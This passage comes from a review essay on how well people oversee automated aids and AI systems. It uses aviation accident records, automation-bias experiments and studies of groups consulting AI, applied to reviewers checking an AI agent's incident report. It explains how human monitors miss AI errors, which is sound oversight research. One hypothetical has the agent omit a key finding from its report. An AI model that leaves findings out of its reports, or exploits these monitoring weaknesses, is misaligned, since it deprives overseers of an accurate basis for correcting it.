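The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, tested this explanation on older cases. *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) covered 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions. The captain was flying in 30 of them. The board then removed every case in which weather played a part, a critical error occurred during taxiing, or the captain took over during the accident. The captain was flying in 13 of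 the 15 accidents that remained. If the captain and first officer were equally likely to be flying, the captain would be flying in 13 or more of 15 accidents less than 1% of the time. The NTSB nevertheless said that it could draw no conclusion from this. Fifteen accidents is a small sample, but the result makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to weather.

Missing records are a harder problem for Becker and Ayton, who could not identify the pilot flying in 1,452 of their events. The totals for captains and first officers would balance only if first officers had been flying in 62% of those. That seems unlikely, though investigators may have been more inclined to record who was flying when they thought it mattered. Captains might also be less willing to report incidents that happened while they were flying, but that would make the recorded difference smaller than the real one. The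 captain's share is highest among events in which the aircraft was destroyed, which cannot go unreported.

### Crew training and the remaining difference

Airlines have tried to fix this for decades. Crew resource management training began around 1980, partly in response to domineering captains and timid co-pilots. It teaches pilots to communicate, share work and question each other, and became compulsory for them in 1995. In 2003 the US aviation regulator replaced the title "pilot not flying" with "pilot monitoring", to stress that the second pilot has a job to do.

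The share of events with the captain flying rose significantly between 2000 and 2020, and Becker and Ayton conclude that the training fails to prevent poor teamwork. Their figures show that training has not removed the difference, but they don't show whether it has helped, because every year they studied came after training became compulsory and they have no untrained crews to compare. The captain's share can also rise while flying becomes safer for everybody, if accidents with the first officer flying fall faster, and the industry's fatal accident rate has declined over the decades.

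Other evidence about the training is thin. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) cites two large reviews, neither limited to aviation, which found that people liked the training and reported better attitudes and behaviour. In both reviews, its effect on an organisation's safety could not be determined. The paper also describes critics who say that many airlines have reduced the training to a box-ticking exercise with recycled slides, so it could fail as airlines deliver it even if the idea is sound.

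### The busy pilot loses track

*Who is flying this plane anyway?* (Jentsch, Barnett and colleagues, 1999) examines losses of situation awareness in more than 300 reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American aviation staff voluntarily report incidents. The pilot flying lost awareness more often than the pilot monitoring. Captains lost awareness and made errors of judgement more often when they were flying than when they were monitoring. In 221 airline incidents from this research, the captain was flying in 142 and the first officer in 79. These findings complicate the view that the junior pilot becomes passive and stops following events when the captain flies.

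Under the theory of passive processing, we would expect the opposite, since the pilot flying is the active one. A likely explanation is that flying takes attention the captain needs for the wider situation. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying. People who do the work themselves may therefore stay engaged with the task but notice less of what else is happening.

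However, incident reports probably exaggerate the difference between the two pilots. If the pilot flying loses track of the situation, the aircraft may leave its assigned altitude within seconds, whereas a lapse by the pilot monitoring usually has no effect and goes unreported as long as the other pilot flies well. The reports are therefore good evidence that captains at the controls get into trouble, but weak evidence that the pilots monitoring them know what is going on.

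### Failing to notice and failing to speak

A captain's error becomes dangerous when the first officer doesn't correct it. Accident investigators often can't tell whether the first officer missed the error or noticed it and kept quiet. The NTSB counted 70 failures to monitor or challenge another crew member in 31 of the 37 accidents it studied, and said it could not determine which had happened. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the regulator, the NTSB explained that an error of perception or attention "rarely leaves a trace in the wreckage".

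Crews made 73 procedural errors, such as missing a checklist item, and the NTSB found that 11 went unchallenged. Of 51 bad tactical decisions, 28 went unchallenged, and 20 of those 28 were failures to act, such as continuing with a landing that the captain should have abandoned. A failure to act is hard to notice, and the other pilot has no obvious moment to object. Questioning a decision also challenges the captain's authority more directly than pointing out a missed switch. The pattern therefore fits both a failure to notice the error and a reluctance to challenge the captain.

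Beveridge and colleagues examined 18 studies of crew roles and found evidence that first officers fail both to notice errors and to speak up about them. Werfelman (2018), in *Role Playing*, a detailed account of their review, reports that captains and first officers made errors at similar rates but captains detected more of them, plausibly because the first officers lacked experience. The review also covered a 1998 experiment in which the pilot monitoring was more assertive about a threat outside the aircraft than about an error by the pilot flying, which suggests a reluctance to correct a colleague. The review found that the difference in status mattered even when the first officer was an expert. A first officer watching a captain fly has to contend with both the captain's higher rank and the authority that whoever is flying tends to gain.

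Becker and Ayton describe a later simulator study that helps to separate knowledge from willingness to act. In it, Behrend and Dehais put 62 airline pilots in a landing that company rules required them to abandon, and only about half did so. Captains were significantly more likely than first officers to call off the landing when they were monitoring, but the two groups did not differ significantly when they were flying. If first officers had understood the situation less well, they should have done worse in both roles. The result suggests that first officers were reluctant to act when monitoring, although monitoring may also require skills that come only with experience.

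Pilots describe the same reluctance. Online surveys in *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making* (Becker, 2024) found that status still discouraged first officers from intervening, and that pilots in general seemed unwilling to take the controls from a colleague. But surveys are bound to favour reluctance as the explanation, because pilots cannot report errors they never noticed.

There is good evidence that some first officers see a problem and stay silent, but nobody knows what share of missed errors their silence accounts for. In *Airline captains should do more supervising and less flying*, Beveridge told Dolan (2018) that much of the evidence came from accidents and incidents, with only a few studies of normal flights.

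The payment reviewers could fail in either way. The network engineer might never look up the server with the expired certificate, or might see that it carried no payments but say nothing because the other two seem convinced. The count of missed errors would be the same in both cases, but better access to the logs would help only in the first. To tell the cases apart, each reviewer could privately write down any doubts before the discussion. A reviewer who writes down a doubt but never raises it in the meeting has failed to speak up.

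### From a captain to an AI system

Some of what goes wrong when captains fly has no obvious equivalent in an AI system, which doesn't tire or have to fly an aircraft while it works on a problem. To the extent that overloaded captains cause the excess of accidents, we can't use the records to predict what happens when people review an AI system's work. An AI system also has no rank and can't damage a reviewer's career, so a reviewer can ask it the same awkward question repeatedly without embarrassment.

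But first officers also keep quiet because they presume that the captain is competent and doubt their own judgement, which can happen without any difference in rank. Reviewers might trust an AI agent more than first officers trust a captain, and question it less. Accident records can't show whether they do, so experiments with automated aids and AI systems are a better test.

First officers are also better prepared to check the captain's flying than many reviewers will be to check an AI system's analysis. They are licensed pilots, take the controls on about half of their flights, and see the same instruments as the captain in real time. The payment reviewers may be out of practice and start from a finished report, though they have more time to check than a crew about to land.

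Every one of these flights had a pilot in the lead, so the records only allow a comparison between crews led by the senior pilot and crews led by the junior one. They include no crews in which both pilots worked out the situation independently before either took charge. The closest parallel would be comparing engineers who check an agent's analysis with engineers who lead the analysis and have the agent check it. The accident records don't show how either team would compare with three engineers investigating on their own.

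The cockpit evidence about failures to act is the most likely to apply to AI. First officers often failed to challenge a captain who didn't act when he or she should have, and an AI system's report can hide an omission in much the same way. For example, a reviewer who confirms a certificate's expiry date may approve a payment agent's report, because nothing in it prompts the reviewer to ask what else changed that day.

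## Experiments with automated aids, one person and pairs

Experimenters can give the same problem to people with and without an aid, and choose when the aid fails. Most participants have been students working at simulated control panels, with aids that raised alarms or recommended an action.

### More help, less understanding

Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. Participants worked with levels of automation from none to full until the expert system failed and they had to decide for themselves. Those who had relied on more automation were less aware of the situation and took longer to decide after the failure. They still perceived the basic facts but understood less of what the facts meant. Participants who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. In the payment failure, an engineer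 in this position could repeat every timestamp and server name in the agent's report without being able to explain why an expired certificate would stop card payments.

Later experiments produced mixed results. In 2014, researchers combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis, which three of the researchers defend in Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. For each experiment, the 2014 group ranked the conditions by how much of the task the machine did, ranked the results, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A value of +1 means more automation always went with a better result, and −1 means it always went with a worse one.

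| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

This is the pattern the National Academies committee called the lumberjack effect. The result for awareness is the weakest of the three. Five of the 11 experiments found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The researchers counted omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness, alongside direct tests such as SAGAT, so part of the evidence that automation reduces awareness is that people made more errors with it.

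The damage was greatest when the machine chose what to do as well as analysing information. In the experiments where it did both, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The exact figure means little, because there were only six such experiments and not all of them measured performance after a breakdown. However, an AI system that leads an analysis usually does both, because it proposes a conclusion and often a repair.

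Few of the 18 experiments used professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off on expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. The operators ran test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. With more support, they handled faults no worse and their awareness scores rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

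Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that the computer support never failed. The fault was a plant valve that did not close, and a working aid may well help people deal with that. They also object that the awareness test asked which readings were important, which an experienced operator knows in advance, rather than what the readings were at the time. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. They add that operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more support, but this is weak evidence because people are poor judges of their own awareness.

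The point about the valve is persuasive, because the nuclear operators were like engineers reading a correct report about a broken payment system, whereas the worry about reviewers concerns an incorrect report. But the reply only removes some evidence against the effect and does not add any for it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and that it remains unknown whether the effect occurs there.

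### An aid that disappears and an aid that is wrong

Users can tell when an aid stops working. The payment reviewers get no such warning when the agent is wrong, because it produces a complete, confidently worded report whether or not it has found the right cause. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared these two kinds of failure. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. One group had no aid. The others had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then either became unavailable or gave a wrong diagnosis.

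People diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with less effort while the automated aid was right. When the aid became unavailable, they took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Their accuracy fell much further when the aid was wrong. This comparison of the two failures is fairer than earlier ones, in which participants had more reason to expect one kind of failure than the other.

Nine of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested people taking over from a machine that had stopped. If Wickens, Clegg and colleagues are right, those nine probably understate the danger for someone reviewing an AI system's conclusion. But their experiment tested only people's first encounter with an error, and a reviewer who has already caught the system making a mistake may be more careful.

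Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied both kinds of error with Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked alone on a simplified flying task. Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

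The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also made six wrong announcements, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. The aid, map and gauges were all on the same screen, and Skitka had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right.

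The students underrated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So people can follow a machine too readily without overrating it, and an organisation that only reminds its reviewers that AI systems make mistakes may be telling them something they already believe.

The students who most agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. This offers some support for the conjecture that people working alone may treat a machine as a colleague who shares the job. However, the students filled in the questionnaire after the task, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour.

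Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84. If only the total mattered, everyone should have had the aid. The argument against it depends on the events it missed being more harmful than the others. They were not in this experiment, but they could be in a cockpit.

### Two people with one aid

Skitka next tested whether a second person would catch what the first missed. She recruited 144 students and formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. All did the same flying task with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

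In each pair, one student was the pilot, who used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The other was the co-pilot, who had 75 multiplication problems to solve as a stand-in for navigation and radio work. Skitka told both students that they were responsible for watching the instruments.

Crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each kind. Pairs did not differ significantly from people working alone on either kind. In the published version, *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) conclude that teams and individuals were equally likely to make each kind of error.

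How much a result of "no significant difference" tells us depends on how small a difference the experiment could detect. If a person working alone misses 1.85 events out of six, two people who watched equally well and independently would both miss only about 0.6. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very likely have detected a gain that large, so the second student clearly provided nothing like an independent check. But the experiment could easily have missed a gain of half an error, so "equally likely" is slightly too strong.

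The experiment does not show why. The co-pilots may have relied on the pilots or been busy with multiplication. Some may have noticed a problem and said nothing, which would have counted as an error because only the pilot could press the buttons. Skitka's measures recorded what the crew did, not what each member had seen, so they leave the same uncertainty as the accident records.

She also varied the crews' training. Some crews learned that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others that they must. The rest learned that they must check and also how people come to rely too much on automated aids and make omission and commission errors.

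| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Crews could check | 3.84 |
| Crews must check | 3.31 |
| Crews must check, and learned about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

The explanation made a significant difference. The order to check had no significant effect, and neither did the word "Verify", which Skitka added to every directive for half of the crews. A banner reading "please check this report" above the agent's findings is therefore unlikely to help much. Even the best-trained crews followed 43% of the wrong directives, although they had the correct reading in front of them.

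None of the training reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that people can check a wrong directive, but they have no cue to look for an event the aid fails to mention, such as the update missing from the payment agent's report.

Results from students acting as a flight crew might not apply to professional pilots. NASA Ames ran a parallel simulator study with trained pilots, and Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in their two-person crews too. But that study had no pilots working alone for comparison, so it shows that a second pilot did not eliminate the errors, but not whether having a second pilot reduced them. Expertise alone seems to offer limited protection. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice did not overcome it.

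### Checking after a colleague

Skitka's pairs watched the same screen at the same time. Reviewers often work in sequence instead, with the second person checking what the first has approved. Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, has studied both arrangements, partly with Dietrich Manzey, and recorded how much people check and how many errors they find.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises two earlier studies of people monitoring an automated chemical plant. In both studies, individuals checked fewer of the machine's decisions when they had a partner than when they were alone. In one of them, individuals with a partner checked so few that the pair together did not check significantly more decisions than one person working alone.

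Cymek and Manzey then had people check the quality of chemical products one after the other, while doing other tasks. When the second person could not see the first person's verdicts, neither checked less than someone working alone. Second checkers who could see the verdicts of a very reliable colleague checked much less and missed more defects. They did not put the effort they saved into the work that was theirs alone, so it is hard to argue that they were redirecting it sensibly. In both arrangements, the two people together still found more defects than one person working alone.

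In the 2024 experiments, participants had no other task to do at the same time. They searched 320 grainy images, made to resemble breast X-rays, for a hidden letter E. The images were blurred except where participants moved the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of each image they uncovered and for how long.

In one experiment, neither member of a pair saw the other's marks, and nobody reduced their effort. An individual working alone found about 40% of the letters, so two independent people should have found about 64% between them, but the pairs found 71%.

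In the other experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner. The marks actually came from a script Cymek had written, which marked every letter correctly in the first three-quarters of the images and none of the nine letters in the last quarter. The results cover 19 people in each group.

| | Alone | Inspecting first | Inspecting second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
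| Letters found, of the last nine | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| False alarms in the whole experiment | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms than either of the other groups. But they did not search significantly less or find significantly fewer letters than people working alone. The large drop in checking among the chemical inspectors did not recur, and Cymek suggests that this is because people had nothing else to do. This explanation agrees with the older finding that complacency appears mainly when tasks compete for attention, but it remains a guess because the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways.

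Cymek's pairs gained a great deal from a second person, while Skitka's gained nothing measurable. One difference is that Cymek's inspectors had no machine directing where both of them looked. The studies also counted success differently. Cymek's partners never met and worked on unconnected computers, and she counted a letter if either person marked it. Skitka's co-pilots had to tell the pilot, who then had to act. The payment reviewers would resemble Skitka's crews in both respects, since they all start from the agent's explanation and an engineer who spots a mistake still has to convince the other two.

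### Looking without noticing

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first inspector with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults, again by moving a sharp window over a blurred picture. Some worked alone. Others received boards on which the robot had already marked defects, and had to find any it had missed. The robot was a real industrial arm that moved over real boards, but it did not inspect them. The researchers had prepared its marks in advance. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 were left unmarked.

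People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.3, so the second group missed more than twice as many. But the groups did not differ significantly in how long they searched or in how much of each board they uncovered, which was around 90%. Both groups said they had tried hard, done well and felt responsible for the task.

The researchers conclude that people who followed the robot still made the movements of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. They cite a similar finding from an experiment with an automated assistant, in which people opened the information that would have revealed an error, missed the error, and afterwards had no idea what the information was. They also cite a study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for the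 situation.

If this is right, a company cannot supervise reviewers by recording which logs they open and how far they scroll. The circuit-board inspectors would have passed such an audit. Asking them how carefully they worked would not have helped either, because they sincerely described themselves as diligent.

The result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. If the robot had made no difference, a gap this large in the expected direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. A gap this large in either direction would occur about twice as often, which is above the usual 5% limit. Cymek and colleagues call for larger studies. The scores also varied more among people who followed the robot, so some of them may have lost concentration while others did not.

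Another possible explanation is that the robot's partners missed defects because they had stopped expecting any, not because they felt that someone else was sharing the work. People working alone found defects throughout the experiment, while those who followed the robot searched 240 images in which there was nothing left to find. Searchers miss more targets when targets are rare, which is why airport security services project fake weapons into X-ray images. Reviewers of a reliable AI system would face similarly long runs of correct reports, so either explanation would apply to them, but the remedies would differ. Making each reviewer personally accountable might reduce loafing, but it would do less for someone who has stopped expecting defects.

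The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and its partners added an average of 3.3, so together they would have found about 98%, compared with about 80% for people working alone. The overall inspection became much better even though each inspector became worse at finding defects, so an organisation can't decide whether to use an AI system just by checking whether its reviewers' own performance falls.

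### From gauges to written reports

Endsley and Kiris, Jamieson and Skraaning, and some of the researchers in the meta-analysis measured awareness by questioning participants. The others counted errors or measured the time and area of a search, so awareness can only be inferred from their results. Neither Skitka nor Cymek compared what two partners believed about the same event, so the experiments with pairs show whether a second person caught errors but provide very little evidence about shared awareness.

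The tasks were also much easier to check than an AI system's analysis. Skitka's students could test any directive by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong, yet they obeyed false directives more than half the time. The payment reviewers would have to search several logs, decide which ones mattered, and judge whether the evidence supported the agent's explanation. People often skip a check that takes a second, so they are unlikely to be more willing to make one that takes 20 minutes. Based on research with older automation, the National Academies committee expected AI systems that carry out a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it, to leave people further out of the loop than any other kind.

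Reviewers might do better with an AI system than these students did with their aids. An engineer who cares about the outcome and has an hour is in a better position than a student who must respond to a gauge within ten seconds. The aids announced an event or marked a spot without giving reasons, while an AI agent's report normally contains an argument, which a reviewer can check for gaps or ask the agent to defend. However, a well-written argument is also much more likely than a flashing message on a control panel to persuade people of something false.

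## Experiments with groups that include or consult an AI system

Groups that review an AI system's work have to pool facts that are each known to only one member, which groups find hard even without an AI system. Psychologists study this problem with the hidden-profile task. They give some facts about a decision to the whole group and each remaining fact to only one member. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by pooling the facts they hold individually.

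Suppose that in the payment failure, all three reviewers know that a certificate expired. Only the network engineer knows that the server carried no payments, only the database engineer knows that connections reached their limit, and only the manager knows about the afternoon's update. Each could reasonably blame the certificate, although together they know enough to reject that explanation.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) conducted a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. Groups talked much more about facts that everyone already had than about facts only one person had. They were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information, and they did better when they mentioned more of the unshared facts. Repeating shared facts also seems to do harm. Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek (2003) found that people were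 more likely to switch from a worse option to a better one when nobody repeated those facts.

Mentioning a fact doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, because people tend to discount facts that conflict with the opinion they already hold. Experiments on this tendency suggest that almost half of groups would still fail even if their members told each other everything. A manager who has settled on the certificate might hear that the server was idle and treat it as a minor detail.

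An AI-written report could make these problems worse, because it gives every reviewer the same facts and the same opinion before they talk. It could also help, because an agent that searches every log can find something that only one engineer would have known and show it to all three. The hidden-profile studies didn't include an AI system, so they can't show which effect is larger.

In Woolley and colleagues' *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), 699 people worked in groups of two to five on many kinds of task. Groups that did well on one kind tended to do well on the others. This general ability was not strongly related to the intelligence of a group's members, but it was higher in groups whose members took more equal turns speaking. An agent that writes twenty pages while three people write a sentence each is an extreme case of unequal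 turns, but the finding is a correlation in groups made up only of people. Members may take equal turns because they already work well together, and reading a long report is different from being talked over.

### A computer pilot in a drone team

Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese, Christopher Myers and colleagues have studied machines as group members in a series of experiments with a simulated drone. A navigator plans the route, a pilot flies the drone and a photographer takes pictures of targets on the ground. Each sees some information that the other two don't. For the photographer to get a usable picture, the pilot needs to know the right speed, altitude and distance from the target before the drone arrives.

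*How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* (Bibyk, Blaha and Myers, 2021) describes an experiment that compared three kinds of pilot. Ten teams had a novice pilot, ten had a human expert, and ten had a computer agent built on a model of human thinking. The teams communicated by text and flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. Their scores depended on how many targets they photographed and how long they left warnings and alarms unresolved.

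Because the agent could not follow references from one message to another, the researchers told all 30 teams, including those with human pilots, to put everything about a point on the route into a single message. Bibyk and colleagues compared these teams with ten teams from an earlier text experiment, who could write as they liked. The earlier teams often spread information over several messages and left out limits that didn't apply, trusting their teammates to understand. Different teams also developed different habits. The instructed teams varied the order of information less than is natural and were more likely to spell out every limit, whether it applied or not.

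Bibyk and colleagues suggest that the earlier teams may have outperformed some of the later ones partly because they were free to develop their own routines. The teams took part in separate experiments, so the difference could have other causes. Still, the machine's limitations affected how people wrote even in teams that had no machine. A company could affect its reviewers in the same way by requiring them to enter every comment in a form that an agent can process.

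Good teammates also offer information before anyone asks for it. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, cite research in which teams generally performed better when their members did this. High-performing teams asked fewer questions and still got the information they needed. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* cites research in which the rate at which teammates passed on critical information correlated strongly with their awareness and with mission success. The payment reviewers would lose this benefit if their agent found the connection limit during its search but left it out of the report because nobody had asked about connections.

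The computer pilot in the drone experiments had one job on the team. It did not lead, and nobody had to review an analysis it had written. It also predated modern language models, which can follow a conversation across several messages. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) add in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* that researchers have mostly designed such agents to do a separate task rather than to depend closely on their teammates. The experiments suggest that a machine's limitations can change how a team communicates, but for these reasons they are weak evidence about people who defer to a capable machine.

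### Replacing a human player

Replacing a team member with a machine can make the team perform worse, even if the machine does its own job better than a person. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski tested this in *Super Mario Meets AI* (2025), using a cooperative video game in which players collect ingredients for a recipe. According to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024), 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds, and an automated player replaced one member of some teams after the sixth. Over the remaining six rounds, these teams collected an average of three fewer ingredients than teams that stayed together.

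Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that teams with an automated player had more coordination failures, even though the automated player was better at the game than the people were. The harm was greatest at first and in teams of low or medium skill. Roberto (2024) notes in *What Happens When Your Team Adds an AI Teammate?* that performance recovered after several rounds. A company that judges a new AI system by its first few weeks might therefore reject one that would work well later.

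The figure of three ingredients includes the harmful effect of losing a familiar partner as well as any from working with a machine, because the comparison is with teams that did not change. The game also depends on moving at the right moment, which matters much less when people read a report. Once the machine had replaced one of the two players, only one person was left, so people could not share awareness with each other.

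### Groups and individuals with the same advice

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to a panel of reviewers. The researchers recruited 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read profiles of criminal defendants from Florida, each with eight facts such as age, current charge and earlier crimes, and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program that several US states have used. Some participants decided alone, and others discussed each case in a chatroom until their group agreed.

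Groups followed the program more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how well they understood the program. When groups overturned a wrong prediction, they were more confident in that decision than individuals were.

Groups can accept more wrong predictions without becoming less accurate, as an invented example with 20 defendants shows. The program is right about 13 of them and wrong about seven.

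| | Person deciding alone | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted, out of 13 | 10 | 12 |
| Wrong predictions accepted, out of 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Correct decisions, out of 20 | 14 | 14 |

The person deciding alone and the group both make 14 correct decisions. The person corrects four of the program's errors but overrules three of its correct predictions, while the group corrects two errors and overrules one correct prediction. The group would therefore be a worse safeguard against the program's mistakes, which a measure of accuracy alone would not show. Whether that matters depends on which errors do more harm. In the payment failure, overruling a correct report might delay the repair by an hour, while accepting a wrong one would leave the fault in place until the next busy evening.

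Judging from the chat logs, members used the program's prediction as a reference point for their first opinions and as a tiebreaker when they disagreed. Everyone had already seen the prediction, so consulting it again added no new opinion, and the program could influence a decision twice. Suppose the network engineer blames the certificate because the agent's report does, the database engineer disagrees, and the manager settles the matter by going back to the report. The certificate explanation now seems to have two supporters against one, although only the agent has investigated it.

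Chiang and colleagues also found that groups whose members had more varied styles of thinking relied less on the program, but were no more accurate or fair. Disagreeing with an AI system more often therefore helps only if reviewers disagree in the right cases, which is difficult without further evidence. Everyone in these groups read the same eight facts, so members had no new information to give each other, and they had no logs to search. Reviewers who can investigate might rely on the AI system less, or at least have a better reason for overruling it.

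The experiment also had no groups that worked without the program, so it doesn't show whether the advice made groups perform worse. It does show that people in groups followed the advice more than people on their own did.

### Thinking before the AI system speaks

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, reached a different conclusion about reliance. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that supplied prewritten answers with reasons. The first nine answers were correct, to build trust, but six of the last ten were wrong. Twenty-two students worked alone with the chatbot, and the other 24 formed six groups of four.

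Every student first had a minute to answer each puzzle privately. Some groups then discussed the puzzle and agreed on an answer before they saw the chatbot's, while others saw the chatbot's answer before their discussion. The chatbot improved the results of both groups and individuals, and helped weaker performers most. Natali and colleagues concluded from error rates and questionnaires that groups relied on the chatbot less than individuals did. They found that discussion with other people improved performance more than the chatbot did.

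The results probably conflict with Chiang's in part because these students committed to an answer before the chatbot gave one. Chiang's participants saw the program's prediction along with the facts of the case, so they may never have formed an independent opinion. The tasks also differed. A student who solves a logic puzzle can usually prove the answer to the other three, but Chiang's participants couldn't prove to each other that a defendant would reoffend. Checking a diagnosis of the payment failure falls between the two. The engineer who knows the server was idle can show the others its traffic records, but still has to persuade them that the update was the cause.

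These are only possible explanations, because neither research team varied both the order and the task. Natali's experiment also had only six groups divided between two orders, so one unusually good group could change the comparison. The groups that saw the chatbot's answer before their discussion had already thought about the puzzle privately, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people read an AI system's conclusion before thinking about the problem themselves, as people who receive a finished report normally do.

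An AI system can help a group by speaking early when it has something correct to add. *It Depends on the Timing* (2023) describes an online experiment in which teams made a decision about developing a new product. Different members held different parts of the information, as in a hidden-profile task, and a chatbot gave them facts critical to the decision. Teams made better decisions when the chatbot gave them these facts in the first half of their discussion rather than the second.

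The chatbot in that experiment supplied facts, whereas the payment agent supplies a conclusion. If the agent first told the reviewers that connections reached their limit at 18:04, they would have more time to work out why. If it first blamed the certificate, they might spend that time discussing certificates. The experiment gives a reason to share facts early, but it doesn't show whether an early explanation would help or hurt, particularly if the explanation was wrong.

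### When language models are in the majority

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, placed language models in groups of three without telling the human participants. They recruited 905 people for ten-minute text discussions. Some groups ranked equipment for surviving a crash in the cold, some discussed an ethical dilemma, and some did a creative writing task. For 266 participants, both of the other group members were language models.

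Yan and colleagues gave each model one of two personalities. Supportive models encouraged the others and tried to build agreement, while contrarian models questioned and disagreed. Participants were poor at telling which teammates were AI, but the personalities still affected them. Contrarian models made the discussion worse and lowered psychological safety, the belief that teammates won't embarrass or punish anyone for speaking up. Supportive models made the discussion better and left psychological safety unchanged.

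An engineer who feels less safe in a review may be less willing to mention a mistake they have found. This matters to designers who use AI systems as devil's advocates, since constant objections could discourage people as well as make them think. But psychological safety was measured with a questionnaire, and a person can feel uncomfortable and still speak up.

The better discussions with supportive models are also hard to interpret. Outside raters judged the quality of the discussion, but a group can have a thoughtful, friendly conversation and still agree on the wrong answer. Yan and colleagues did not give the models an analysis for people to check, so the raters had no reason to look for errors that a group had missed. Because participants thought they were probably talking to people, the experiment also can't show how much they would defer to a known AI system. It does show that a model's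 manner can change how people discuss a problem, apart from the accuracy of its statements.

### Many of the teams contain one person

There are few experiments on groups that include or consult an AI system. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, searched for experiments on human-AI teams published before April 2025 and found 54 studies in 53 papers. Thirty-four of the papers studied one person with one AI system, and only seven studied two people with one AI system.

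The AI system advised people in 32 of the 54 studies and managed them in two. In 18, a person accepted or rejected a recommendation and made the final decision. This resembles a reviewer's job, but many of these studies used simple tasks such as classifying pictures. Games were the most common field of application. Hughes and Habli included only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so they will have missed relevant experiments that used other terms. Chiang's paper, for example, doesn't have the phrase in either place.

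Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers in full to find out who had worked with whom. Twenty-seven were about one person and one AI system, and 23 were about several people working as peers. The rest included studies of workplaces, clinics and classrooms, and papers with no identifiable team. Fourteen of the 27 one-person papers still described their results in terms such as "teamwork", "coordination" or "team performance".

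In one medical study, endoscopists looked at videos of lesions with and without AI support. In another, doctors and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent. Only the second can show whether colleagues speak up to each other. Combining them as evidence about clinical teamwork would treat individual decisions as if they were conversations.

Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI system's output. Studies of shared awareness need this detail because the same result could mean quite different things depending on who saw the output. If all three payment reviewers read the agent's report, they may all adopt the same mistake. If only the manager reads it, the two engineers may still investigate independently, although the manager could pass the mistake on to them.

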